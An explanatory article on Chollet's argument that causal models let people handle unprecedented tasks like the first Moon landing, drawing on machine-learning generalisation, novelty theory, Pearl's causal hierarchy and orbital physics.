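# Causal models and trial-and-error learning in novel situations: the Moon-landing argument

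## The Moon-landing argument

The Moon-landing argument concerns how human thought differs from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program improves by processing data. No crew had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11 in July 1969, so the engineers had no earlier crewed landings to learn from. According to the argument, they succeeded because they had a causal model, a representation of what causes what, which can predict the result of an action no one has taken before. On this view, a machine that learns only from examples, or by trying things and keeping what works, would have had no relevant experience to use.

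The best-known version comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on The Keras Blog, he considered how to find the launch parameters that will land a rocket on the Moon. He wrote that a neural network would need "thousands or even millions of launch trials" to learn them reliably. People can instead work out the physics and "derive an exact solution" that gets the rocket there in one or a few attempts.

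Chollet also gave an everyday example, in which a network controls a human body and has to learn to move around a city without getting hit by cars. The body would have to die many thousands of times, in various situations, before the network inferred that cars are dangerous and developed ways to avoid them. In a new city, the network would have to relearn most of this. People learn to avoid cars without dying, and Chollet gave the same explanation as for the rocket: they can model situations they have never experienced.

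The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, repeats both examples almost word for word, but raises the lower figure for the launches from thousands to tens of thousands. Chollet estimated that models had grown by four or five orders of magnitude by then, and he thought the problem remained. Later in the same chapter, though, he describes newer methods that he regards as a real change.

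### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Data go in as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the angle and thrust of a launch. The network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's output is the answer, such as the label for the photograph or the distance by which the rocket will miss. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

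Training means finding good weights. At the start the weights are random and the answers are useless. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the network's answers fall from the desired ones. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The training program then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

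new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples, and almost all current AI systems depend on it.

Gradient descent works only if small changes in the weights produce gradual changes in the output. Chollet emphasized this smoothness, describing a trained network as one long, smooth geometric transformation from inputs to outputs. He compared it to uncrumpling a ball of paper, with each layer acting like one small movement of the hands. Predicting between known points is called interpolation, and a smooth curve through many closely spaced points has little room to go wrong there. Predicting beyond the points is called extrapolation, and training puts little direct constraint on the curve in that region.

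People can train a network in several ways. In supervised learning, they supply the right answer with every example, such as the label "cat" or "dog" for each of thousands of photographs. In reinforcement learning, the machine form of trial and error, the system acts without being given the answers. A reward signal measures how well it did, and training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave two examples in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, started with a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had none, and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself for three days.

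A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Developers then train the model further with examples of good responses and with reinforcement learning, a stage known as post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more initial training. That shift is relevant to Chollet's case because the model he criticises in *Deep Learning with Python* has weights that stay fixed once training ends. He likens it to a static database, since it can use only what it has already stored when it faces a new problem.

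### Local and extreme generalisation

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not among the training examples. A classifier trained on labelled pictures of cats and dogs has generalised if it sorts new pictures correctly. Chollet argued in 2017 that neural networks achieve only local generalisation, which works for new cases very close to past data and breaks down quickly beyond them. He thought people are capable of extreme generalisation, which means adapting to radically new situations with very little or no new data. They do this by combining familiar concepts into something they have never met, as when they picture a horse wearing jeans or plan what to do after winning the lottery.

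Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined these terms more exactly. He defined local generalisation as the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, given a dense enough sample of examples. The distribution is the range of cases, and their frequencies, from which the training examples came. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Between the two he placed broad generalisation, which covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. His examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

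A situation may be new to a program but familiar to the engineer who wrote it. Chollet therefore distinguished system-centric generalisation, to situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, to situations neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For humans, evolutionary history takes the developer's place in his account. A Moon landing is new in both senses, because the astronauts had never made one and their ancestors had experienced nothing that could have shaped an instinct for it.

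The rocket example depends heavily on the phrase "dense sample." Simple arithmetic can produce Chollet's figure of up to millions of launches, though he did not derive it himself. Suppose a launch has six adjustable quantities, and a learner must see ten settings of each in every combination with the others. That makes 10⁶ launches, or a million, and a seventh quantity would make it ten million. A physicist does not need to try every combination because Newton's laws connect the quantities, so she can use the masses and forces to calculate a path for settings that nobody has tried. How many combinations a learner must try depends on its prior knowledge, which comes from its design or from earlier learning. The network in Chollet's example seems to have almost none.

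### The four premises

Dividing Chollet's reasoning into four premises makes it easier to see what kind of evidence could support or undermine it. Chollet did not set it out in numbered steps himself.

1. Some tasks, such as the first Moon landing, offer no examples to learn from. The evidence here is historical, and concerns how much of the task resembled things people had already done. Chollet does not believe in absolute novelty. In *Deep Learning with Python* he writes that "nothing is ever truly without precedent", and that a future which shared no common ground with the past would defeat any intelligence. The premise is therefore plausible only if it means that the task as a whole lacked examples, however familiar some of its parts were.

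2. People succeeded there in few attempts because they reasoned from a causal model. This combines a count with an explanation. The count depends on whether an attempt means a flight to the lunar surface or also includes every engine firing and rehearsal on the way to it. To check the explanation one has to know which quantities the engineers calculated and which they had to find by testing, and the Apollo record contains a good deal of both. Experiments that give people unfamiliar problems also bear on it, because they can show how far people plan from a model and how far they simply try things.

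3. A system that learns only from examples or by trial and error needs dense coverage of the situations it will meet. Theorems about learning can establish what a learner is able to infer from given data under given assumptions. Experimenters can train a system on one range of cases and test it on another. One system of this kind that reliably coped far outside its training distribution would be enough to refute the premise as a general rule, whereas a failure tells against the particular system and its training.

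4. Current AI systems learn only in that way and form no models of new situations. Researchers can look inside a network for a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings from which it can predict what follows from its actions. They can also give AI systems games with unfamiliar rules, or problems that no one has solved, and see what happens. The answer may change with each generation of systems. In the same 2017 post on The Keras Blog, Chollet wrote that even millions of examples could not train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the software. Language models now do this routinely.

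The conclusion is that people, unlike current AI systems, can handle unprecedented tasks by using causal models. A critic may agree that the landing had no precedent, that the engineers reasoned from physics and that blind trial and error would have failed, but still think that current AI systems have acquired causal models of their own. Another may share all of Chollet's doubts about neural networks but think the landing is a poor illustration of human reasoning, because the engineers tested so much.

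The step between the last two premises is the most open to dispute. Chollet infers what a trained network can represent from how it was trained, which is by fitting a smooth curve to data. But a system can both learn from examples and have a causal model. Physicists developed their models partly by studying many observations. If a network can extract a usable model from plentiful data about familiar situations, it may be able to apply that model to situations it has no data about, and the lack of earlier landings would then matter much less.

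### Other uses of the landing

In earlier writing, Yudkowsky used the Moon landing to make a different argument. Human brains evolved on the savanna, where a talent for rocketry was no advantage, yet humans later walked on the Moon. He took this as evidence that the brain has a general ability to find ways to reach goals that did not come from evolution.

Yudkowsky's MIRI reply responds to a separate essay in which Chollet denied that there could be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI systems designing better AI systems. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, much as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered that the human problem is far more general, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". But he said this generality is limited. The Moon has a lot in common with the Earth, such as the charge of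 an electron, and lessons from past experience still work there. A person in a universe without such regularities would be helpless.

The two men largely agree about people and the regularities they rely on, but they draw nearly opposite lessons about machines. Chollet uses the landing to show what neural networks lack, while Yudkowsky uses it to show how far a more general learner can outstrip its relatives. He pointed out that the smartest chimpanzees build no rockets, yet nobody could have inferred from this that humans would never reach the Moon. He also saw no sharp divide between AlphaGo Zero and a person, only learners that master successively more general classes of problem. AlphaGo Zero is fairly weak support for that view, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play unlimited practice games, while a first Moon landing allows no such practice.

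In online debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, some sceptics apply the same thought to the definition of AGI. They require a system to be able to solve a problem with no training examples whenever a person can. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the closely related claim that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data. Its main example is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the game's Grandmaster level. For comparison, the post assumes a professional who has played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35. Even this deliberate exaggeration comes to only 23 years of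 continuous play, so the human learns more than 2,500 times faster.

The ratio leaves out what a human player already knows from the rest of life, such as how maps, armies and written instructions work. It also concerns a game with abundant examples, so it is evidence more about what dense coverage requires than about tasks with no examples. The same post claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That claim is now out of date, most clearly in mathematics.

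A rival reading credits the landing to accumulated experience. No group of people straight from the savanna could have built a Saturn V. The Americans who did had centuries of mathematics and metallurgy behind them, and they put its development under Wernher von Braun, who had already built rockets for Germany in the Second World War. Chollet similarly described human intelligence as "largely externalized" in the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, contained in civilisation, including its books, computers and science, more than in the brain. The reading also affects his car example, because a child who stays out of the road has usually heard many warnings from adults who know what cars do. If this reading is right, a network that has seen only launches is a poor comparison for the Apollo engineers, and a system that had first read their library would be a closer one.

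## What makes a situation novel

A situation is novel for a learner when it differs from everything in that learner's past data in a way that matters for what to do. A network trained only on launches and an engineer with a physics library would therefore not face the same novelty on the way to the Moon. How the learner represents its data also matters, because the learner cannot take account of a difference that its representation leaves out.

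Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put this idea into mathematical form. They start from a record, E, of every state of the world that a system has experienced, and a function, D, that measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of a task. In outline, a new state w is novel if

D(w, e) > δ for every e in E

where the threshold δ depends on how much difference the task can tolerate. The framework also separates the state of the world from what the system observes, since sensors pick up only part of it.

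Boult and colleagues used the example of CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast the angle is changing. It does not observe gravity or the strength of its own pushes, and Boult and colleagues gave it wrong values for these. The further its assumed pushing force was from the true one, the worse it predicted the next state, but reasonable errors made no difference to how well it balanced the pole. It failed only when the pushes were too weak to counter gravity, or so strong that one push tipped the pole past the limit. The program acts fifty times a second, so it can correct most of its mistakes before they matter. A spacecraft that coasts for days between engine firings has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

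Novelty can also mean a difference between two environments, regardless of who is in them. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) uses this definition because it lets researchers compare several systems on the same change. Under the learner-relative definition, two systems face the same novelty only if they have had identical experience. The Moon-landing argument depends on the learner-relative definition because it is about what a network has available to learn from.

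### Four kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new value of a familiar variable. For example, someone who has dropped stones from towers up to 50 metres high may drop one from 100 metres.

A situation can also be novel because it combines familiar parts in a new way. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives the example of a sofa with a leopard-print cover. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classifies the sofa as a leopard. Even a very large collection of photographs will leave out many pairings of object and pattern.

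In a third kind of novel situation, the rules change. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of simple grid worlds for testing how AI agents respond to novelty, includes a door that at first needs one key and later needs two at once. The agent's available actions and the kinds of observation it receives stay the same, but its old plan no longer works. Other changes open a shorter route, which an agent that keeps to its old plan may never discover.

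The hardest kind of novel situation involves something the learner has no concept of. Chollet imagines a person from the 17th century who sees a jet plane and describes it as a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. The description makes sensible use of what the person knows, but it contains nothing about engines.

Ord (2024) gives a geometric version of this problem in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Suppose all the data lie along a single line in a wider space, and the learner has to predict what happens off the line. Ord calls this hyperpolation and shows that it sometimes works. For example, a lamp near a wall can throw a patch of light whose edge is a hyperbola. Someone who sees only the wall can guess that the light forms a cone, and then predict which points in the room it reaches. The guess is reasonable because a cone is a simpler shape than the curve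 it leaves on the wall. Ord sees little hope of identifying the full shape when it is more complicated than the visible slice.

The same change can be a new value for one learner and a changed rule for another. A physicist's equations include gravity as a variable, so she can treat the Moon's weaker gravity as a new value. Gravity is not among the four numbers the CartPole program observes, so weaker gravity would be a changed rule for the program: the same push in the same position would have a different result. A good causal model is useful partly because it turns some changed rules into new values.

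### Inside and outside the data

People often treat "novel" as meaning "outside the data". To make this precise, researchers represent each case as a point whose coordinates are its measurements. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Mathematically, it consists of every weighted average of the points:

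x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where no α is negative and they add up to 1

Interpolation usually means predicting for a point inside the hull, and extrapolation means predicting for a point outside it. Ord uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the hull that lie in directions along which the data already vary.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by the usual definition successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time. A new case is outside the convex hull of the data if some weighted sum of its measurements is higher than the same sum for every case in the data. With two measurements, there are few ways for this to happen. A photograph has thousands of measurements, one or more for each pixel, so almost every new photograph will have some weighted sum that is higher than for all the old ones. The volume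 of a high-dimensional shape also lies mostly near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had pointed out. In a ball with 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius.

Balestriero and colleagues relied on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball with d dimensions. For large d, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of earlier points exceeds about

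2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion points. The result also held for real images. An ImageNet-trained network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the researchers checked how many of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% when they used only 10 of the 512 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They concluded that networks already in use were extrapolating, often with better results than people, and that whether a case lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will get it right.

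This refutes the simple claim that networks fail whenever they leave the hull of their data, but Chollet's claim is different. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that interpolating between images means moving along a curved surface, called a manifold, that contains the valid digits and occupies a tiny part of the space of possible images. It does not mean averaging their pixels, since the average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit. Similarly, a house halfway along a bending road between two villages is between them for anyone who travels by road, but it is not on the straight line that joins them on a map, which is their hull.

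Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this reading on small networks that classified digits and everyday objects. The last layer before each network's answer contained 128 numbers. A second network compressed these to eight or four with almost no loss of accuracy, and the vast majority of test images were inside the hull there. With 16 numbers, only about half were, so the study could directly compare images inside the hull with images outside it. An image's distance from the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull. The networks tended to do well on images just outside the hull and worse on images inside it that were far from any example.

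That supports Chollet's idea of local generalisation, but only for ordinary test images from the same collections as the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot also measured distance within each network's representation, and the best networks placed new images close to familiar ones. A case can be far from the training data in one representation and close in another. The finding therefore sets no fixed limit on where networks can succeed, because the limit depends on the representation each network learns.

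### Two laws of gravity

Falling stones show how little the data alone may settle. Suppose that a learner has timed many of them and is considering two laws. The first makes the acceleration, a, constant. The second makes it fall with the square of the distance r from the Earth's centre, where R is the Earth's radius:

- Constant gravity: a = 9.8 m/s²
- Inverse-square gravity: a = 9.8 × (R/r)² m/s²

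At the top of a 100-metre tower, the second law gives an acceleration of 9.7997 m/s². A stone takes about four and a half seconds to fall from there, and the times predicted by the two laws differ by about 0.00006 seconds, far too little for a 17th-century clock to measure. Dropping more stones from the same tower would not help much to distinguish the laws, and choosing the simpler formula would mean choosing the wrong one. At the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, the first law still gives 9.8 m/s², while the second gives 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 m/s².

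Isaac Newton had a way to decide, because the Moon itself is a falling body. In *The Mathematical Principles*, first published in 1687, he took its distance as 60 Earth radii and its orbital period as 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes. From these he calculated that if the Moon lost its orbital motion, it would fall 15 1/12 Paris feet, or about 4.9 metres, in the first minute. If gravity follows the inverse-square law, it is 60 × 60 times stronger at the Earth's surface than at the Moon's distance. The distance a body falls from rest grows with the square of the time, so a stone on Earth should fall those 4.9 metres in one second instead of sixty. Christiaan Huygens's pendulum measurements in Paris gave almost exactly that figure. Newton added that if gravity and the force on the Moon were separate forces, both would act on a stone and it would fall twice as far in the same time.

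The physics behind Apollo therefore already relied on lunar data. A spacecraft on its way to the Moon travels between two distances at which people had measured the Earth's pull. This rules out a strong version of premise 1, in which the engineers had no relevant data about conditions at the Moon, but not the weaker version, which is about the task as a whole. A network that learns to connect launch settings with landing places cannot use the Moon's orbit, because the orbit is not a launch trial. Only a learner that treats a stone, a moon and a spacecraft as cases of one law can use it as evidence about rockets. This helps Chollet's argument, but makes it depend on the ability to use data of a different kind rather than on a lack of data.

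### Why no learner can handle total novelty

Newton openly assumed that nature is "always consonant to itself" when he generalized from stones and moons to all bodies. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what could justify such an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument in two parts. Logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in the idea that bread will stop nourishing us tomorrow. Past experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume thought that people infer the future from the past out of habit, and he did not suggest that they should stop.

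The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematically related to Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A learning algorithm is any rule that predicts each morning's bowl from the earlier ones, and there are 128 such rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A rule that expects the past to continue therefore has the same record across the eight histories as a rule that expects the opposite.

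If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this condition makes each morning a fair coin toss, unaffected by the mornings before, and so assumes that there is nothing to learn. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, draws the more useful lesson that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well its built-in preferences match the real world. The theorems apply to both engineers and neural networks and don't determine which has the better preferences for a given problem, so they give no reason to trust an engineer over a neural network. For premise 3, they imply that even dense coverage would not be enough for a learner with no preferences, which would have to see every case.

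*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a learner's preferences cannot come entirely from its own earlier successes or from ancestors who survived. Its example is an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that gives a whole number from 0 to 18 for every input in the same range. Each day brings one input, and only creatures that return the same number survive. Suppose the population began with all possible rules in equal numbers, and the first three inputs were 4, 8 and 11. If the fourth input is a new one, such as 0, the survivors do no better than chance, because equal numbers of them return each possible answer. Selection can strengthen a preference only if some rules were already more common than others in the starting population.

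Ebtekar and colleagues think that nature tends towards simple rules, since simple molecular machinery produces them more often than complicated ones. They propose that a learner should favour short computer programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has. Such a preference is only a starting point. In the gravity example, constant gravity is the shorter law, but the Moon's orbit rules it out.

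Chollet's answer concerns the world more than the learner. His kaleidoscope hypothesis, named after the toy in which mirrors turn a few glass beads into endless patterns, holds that experience seems endlessly new but consists of a fairly small number of elements in changing combinations. An intelligent learner extracts these elements as abstractions and recombines them when it meets something new. The success of physics is good evidence for a version of this hypothesis, since one law covers stones, moons and spacecraft. But nobody has counted the elements, and the hypothesis explains new combinations of familiar elements better than situations that require a concept the learner lacks. The 17th-century observer can combine familiar concepts into "metal bird" but would still have no reason to avoid the engine intake.

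Chollet accepts that deep learning models acquire abstractions fairly well during training, although they need far more data than people do. He considers it a more serious fault that the classic models cannot recombine those abstractions when given a new problem, and he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test that ability.

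## How a causal model answers questions no one has observed

A person can sometimes work out what an action will do before anyone has tried it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early account of how this might happen. He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It can try several actions on the model, pick the best and react to a situation before it arises. An animal can therefore avoid a danger without "repeated bitter experience". Chollet made a similar point in 2017 about people who learn to avoid cars without dying.

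Craik divided the process into three steps. An engineer who designs a bridge translates it into numbers and other symbols, reasons with the symbols, and translates the answer back into a claim about the bridge. If the reasoning is right, the answer is the one he would have got by building the bridge and sending a train over it. Craik thought machines could do this too. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to add oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide at a port. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counted it as a model because it works like the tide in the respects that matter. He added that any working model is an analogy, and is bound to break down somewhere.

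His definition covers representations, predictive models and causal models. A representation is anything whose states stand for the states of something else, as a barometer's needle stands for the air pressure. A predictive model uses known facts to estimate unknown ones. A causal model can also give the result of an action that interferes with the normal course of events. Kelvin's machine is a good predictive model but a poor causal one. Once its operators had set it up from a port's past tide records, it could forecast high water there for years ahead. It could not predict how a new harbour wall would change the tide, because no part of it stood for the shape of the harbour.

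### Seeing, doing and imagining

The standard mathematics of causal models comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021) criticises attempts to build intelligence from data alone. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as four things: a set U of background variables that the model does not explain, a set V of variables that it does explain, a function for each variable in V, and the probabilities of the background variables. Each function has the form

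vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ are the direct causes of vᵢ within the model (its "parents") and uᵢ are the background variables that affect it. The arrow works in one direction only. A change on the right changes the left, but forcing a new value on the left does nothing to the right.

A barometer makes a small example. Suppose that the air pressure is low on 30% of days, that rain follows on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others, and that the barometer is always exact. The model has three assignments:

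- Pressure ← U₁, which is low on 30% of days
- Reading ← Pressure
- Rain ← f(Pressure, U₂), where U₂ covers everything else that affects the rain

Pearl distinguished three levels of question that such a model can answer. The first level is association, or what one observation implies about another. Someone who sees a low reading should expect rain with probability

P(rain | low reading) = 0.90

The second level is intervention, which means setting a variable by action. Pearl writes this with the operator "do". If someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low", the model replaces the second assignment with Reading ← low and leaves the others alone. The pressure is still low on only 30% of days, so

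P(rain | do(low reading)) = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34

This is the overall chance of rain, since moving the needle has no effect on the weather. Both answers are correct, but anyone who used the first to predict the result of pushing the needle would be badly wrong.

At the third level are counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. On a day when the reading was low and it rained, would it have rained if someone had held the needle at "high"? In this model it certainly would:

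P(rain with the needle held at high | low reading, rain) = 1

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between the first two levels with an invented medical example. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in people with the resistance. The survival records therefore reflect which patients took the drug as well as the drug's effect.

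The same example shows how to calculate a counterfactual, in this case how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the facts that these patients were untreated and died to update the background variables, which shows that nearly all of them lacked the resistance. Action sets their treatment to "yes", and prediction runs the model again, with the result that about 2% of them would have lived.

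### What the records leave open

The barometer's owner can calculate 0.34 only because she already knows which way the arrows point. Suppose that she did not, and considered a rival model in which the needle itself brings the rain:

Rain ← f(Reading, U₂)

The barometer is exact, so the rival model produces the same daily records of pressure, reading and rain as the first one. Even a thousand years of records would not distinguish the two models. But in the rival model, pushing the needle to "low" gives a 90% chance of rain, so a few days of pushing it would tell them apart.

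Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that information at one level almost never determines all the answers at the level above. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For the step from observation to intervention, there are no exceptions. The proof assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no loops in which a variable indirectly causes itself. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the mechanisms beyond the lower-level data. Two models that produce the same records can still predict the same effect for a particular action, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) concerns how to certify that they do.

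Experiments leave some questions open as well. Suppose someone could set the air pressure at will, and found rain on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. Perhaps 10% of days are rainy at either pressure, 80% only at low pressure, and 10% at neither. Or perhaps 90% are rainy only at low pressure and the other 10% only at high pressure. Every experiment would give the same results in both cases, because nobody can run the same day at both pressures. But the cases differ on whether a rainy low-pressure day would have been dry at high pressure. The chance that it would have rained anyway is one in nine in the first case and zero in the second.

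*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result about this upper step. If an assumption is strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments, no statistical test could verify it, even with unlimited ideal experiments. Ibeling and Icard compare this result to the no-free-lunch theorems, which also show that a learner must bring its own assumptions. They note an exception for fully deterministic models, where each action has one definite result and experiments do determine the counterfactuals. This exception matters for spaceflight because the path of a coasting spacecraft is close to deterministic.

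The hierarchy theorem gives only partial support to premise 3. Bareinboim and colleagues match supervised learning with the first level and reinforcement learning with the second, because a system that acts and sees what follows is collecting the results of interventions. Such a system can learn the effects of pushing the needle by pushing it. It has no guarantee about actions it has never tried, but neither do people. Astronomers could only watch the planets, yet Newton's followers used those observations to calculate the paths of objects that people would launch. The theorem allows this because they added Newton's assumption that one law covers everything with mass. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that where scientists have found the mechanisms themselves, as may be possible in Newtonian physics, they can "read off" the answer to any causal question by calculation.

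### The speed needed to reach the Moon

A simplified flight to the Moon shows how to read an answer off a causal model. A spacecraft circles the Earth at a height of 185 km. It fires its engine once to speed up in its direction of travel, then coasts. How fast must it be moving after the firing to coast as far out as the Moon's orbit?

Two quantities stay the same while the spacecraft coasts. One is its energy per kilogram, v²/2 − μ/r, where v is its speed, r its distance from the Earth's centre and μ a number for the strength of the Earth's gravity. The other is its angular momentum, which at the nearest and farthest points of the path is proportional to distance times speed. If r₁ is the nearest distance and r₂ the farthest, combining the two facts gives the speed needed at r₁:

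v² = 2μ × (1/r₁ − 1/(r₁ + r₂))

The Earth's equatorial radius is 6,378 km, so r₁ is 6,563 km. The Moon's average distance, r₂, is 384,400 km, and μ is 398,600 km³/s². These values give a speed of 10.93 km/s. In the circular orbit, where r₂ equals r₁, the same formula gives 7.79 km/s, so the engine has to add about 3.1 km/s.

All three inputs rest on measurement. Surveyors had measured the size of the Earth, and astronomers had found the Moon's distance by sighting it from widely separated places. The value of μ is the acceleration of a falling body at the Earth's surface multiplied by the square of the Earth's average radius: 0.00982 km/s² × (6,371 km)² is about 398,600. Calculating 10.93 km/s from these numbers required no launch, and an 18th-century astronomer could have done it with slightly less accurate figures. In Pearl's notation, the formula predicts the effect of do(v = 10.93 km/s)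 before anyone had deliberately made anything move that fast.

The formula can also be used to calculate how accurate the firing must be. The firing speed is close to 11.02 km/s, at which the spacecraft would escape from the Earth, so a small increase in speed greatly lengthens the path. An error of 1 m/s, less than one part in ten thousand, moves the far point by about 4,200 km, which is more than the Moon's diameter. An error of one part in ten thousand in μ would move it by about 2,300 km. Reaching the Moon therefore required careful measurements as well as a correct law.

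By contrast, a learner with no law has only the records of three firings, which reached 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 km/s. It draws the one parabola through all three results and extends it.

| Speed after firing (km/s) | Farthest distance, from the law (km) | Farthest distance, from the parabola (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 7,309 | 7,309 |
| 8.5 | 9,634 | 9,634 |
| 9.0 | 13,136 | 13,136 |
| 10.0 | 30,570 | 23,670 |
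| 10.5 | 64,500 | 30,700 |
| 10.9284 | 384,400 | 37,700 |

The parabola fits the three flights perfectly but is wrong by a factor of ten at the Moon. More flights at higher speeds would improve it, which is the dense coverage Chollet has in mind. But a learner that somehow found the energy equation from the same three flights would need no more. A learner could find either one from these records, and researchers have since trained networks on orbits to see which kind of model they learn.

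The calculation is much simpler than a real flight plan because it leaves out the pull of the Moon, which dominates the last part of the trip, and the smaller pull of the Sun. Newton's law covers both, so a computer can add them and work out the path in small steps. The formula doesn't predict whether the engine will light or how much speed a given burn will produce.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

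Only some models that fit all the evidence keep working beyond it. To explain which ones do, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues in *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its details without ruining its account of the facts.

Deutsch's example is the cause of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter Persephone returns to the underworld, as a marriage contract and a magic seed compel her to do each year. The myth predicts that winter comes every year and arrives everywhere at once, which a traveller could test. But almost every detail could be different. Deutsch invents a version that fits the same observations, in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by cooling the underworld and driving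 its hot air up to the surface. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm during their winter, they could have added that Demeter sends the warmth away from wherever she is.

Seasons occur because the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Each part of this explanation is needed, and other knowledge constrains it, such as the fact that a surface facing a fire gets hotter than one at an angle to it. Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who knows nothing of the world south of Ethiopia or north of Shetland. From the tilt alone, she can predict that the midsummer sun doesn't set in some places and that the seasons are the opposite of hers in others. She could avoid these strange predictions by claiming that the tilt causes seasons only in the known world. That theory would match all her evidence, but it would no longer explain the seasons,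 even in the known world.

Deutsch uses the term "reach" for this ability of an explanation to solve problems it was not created to solve. A rule of thumb may also have reach, but its user cannot tell how much. For example, someone who has watched many magicians can predict that the ball under the cup will vanish, but he has to know how the trick is done to know whether it would work with a lighted candle.

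Newton's law of gravity is hard to vary in Deutsch's sense. If gravity weakened with the distance to the power of 2.1 instead of 2, the Moon would fall about 3.3 metres towards the Earth in one minute, not the 4.9 metres that Newton calculated from its orbit. The parabola is easy to vary because one could be fitted to any three results.

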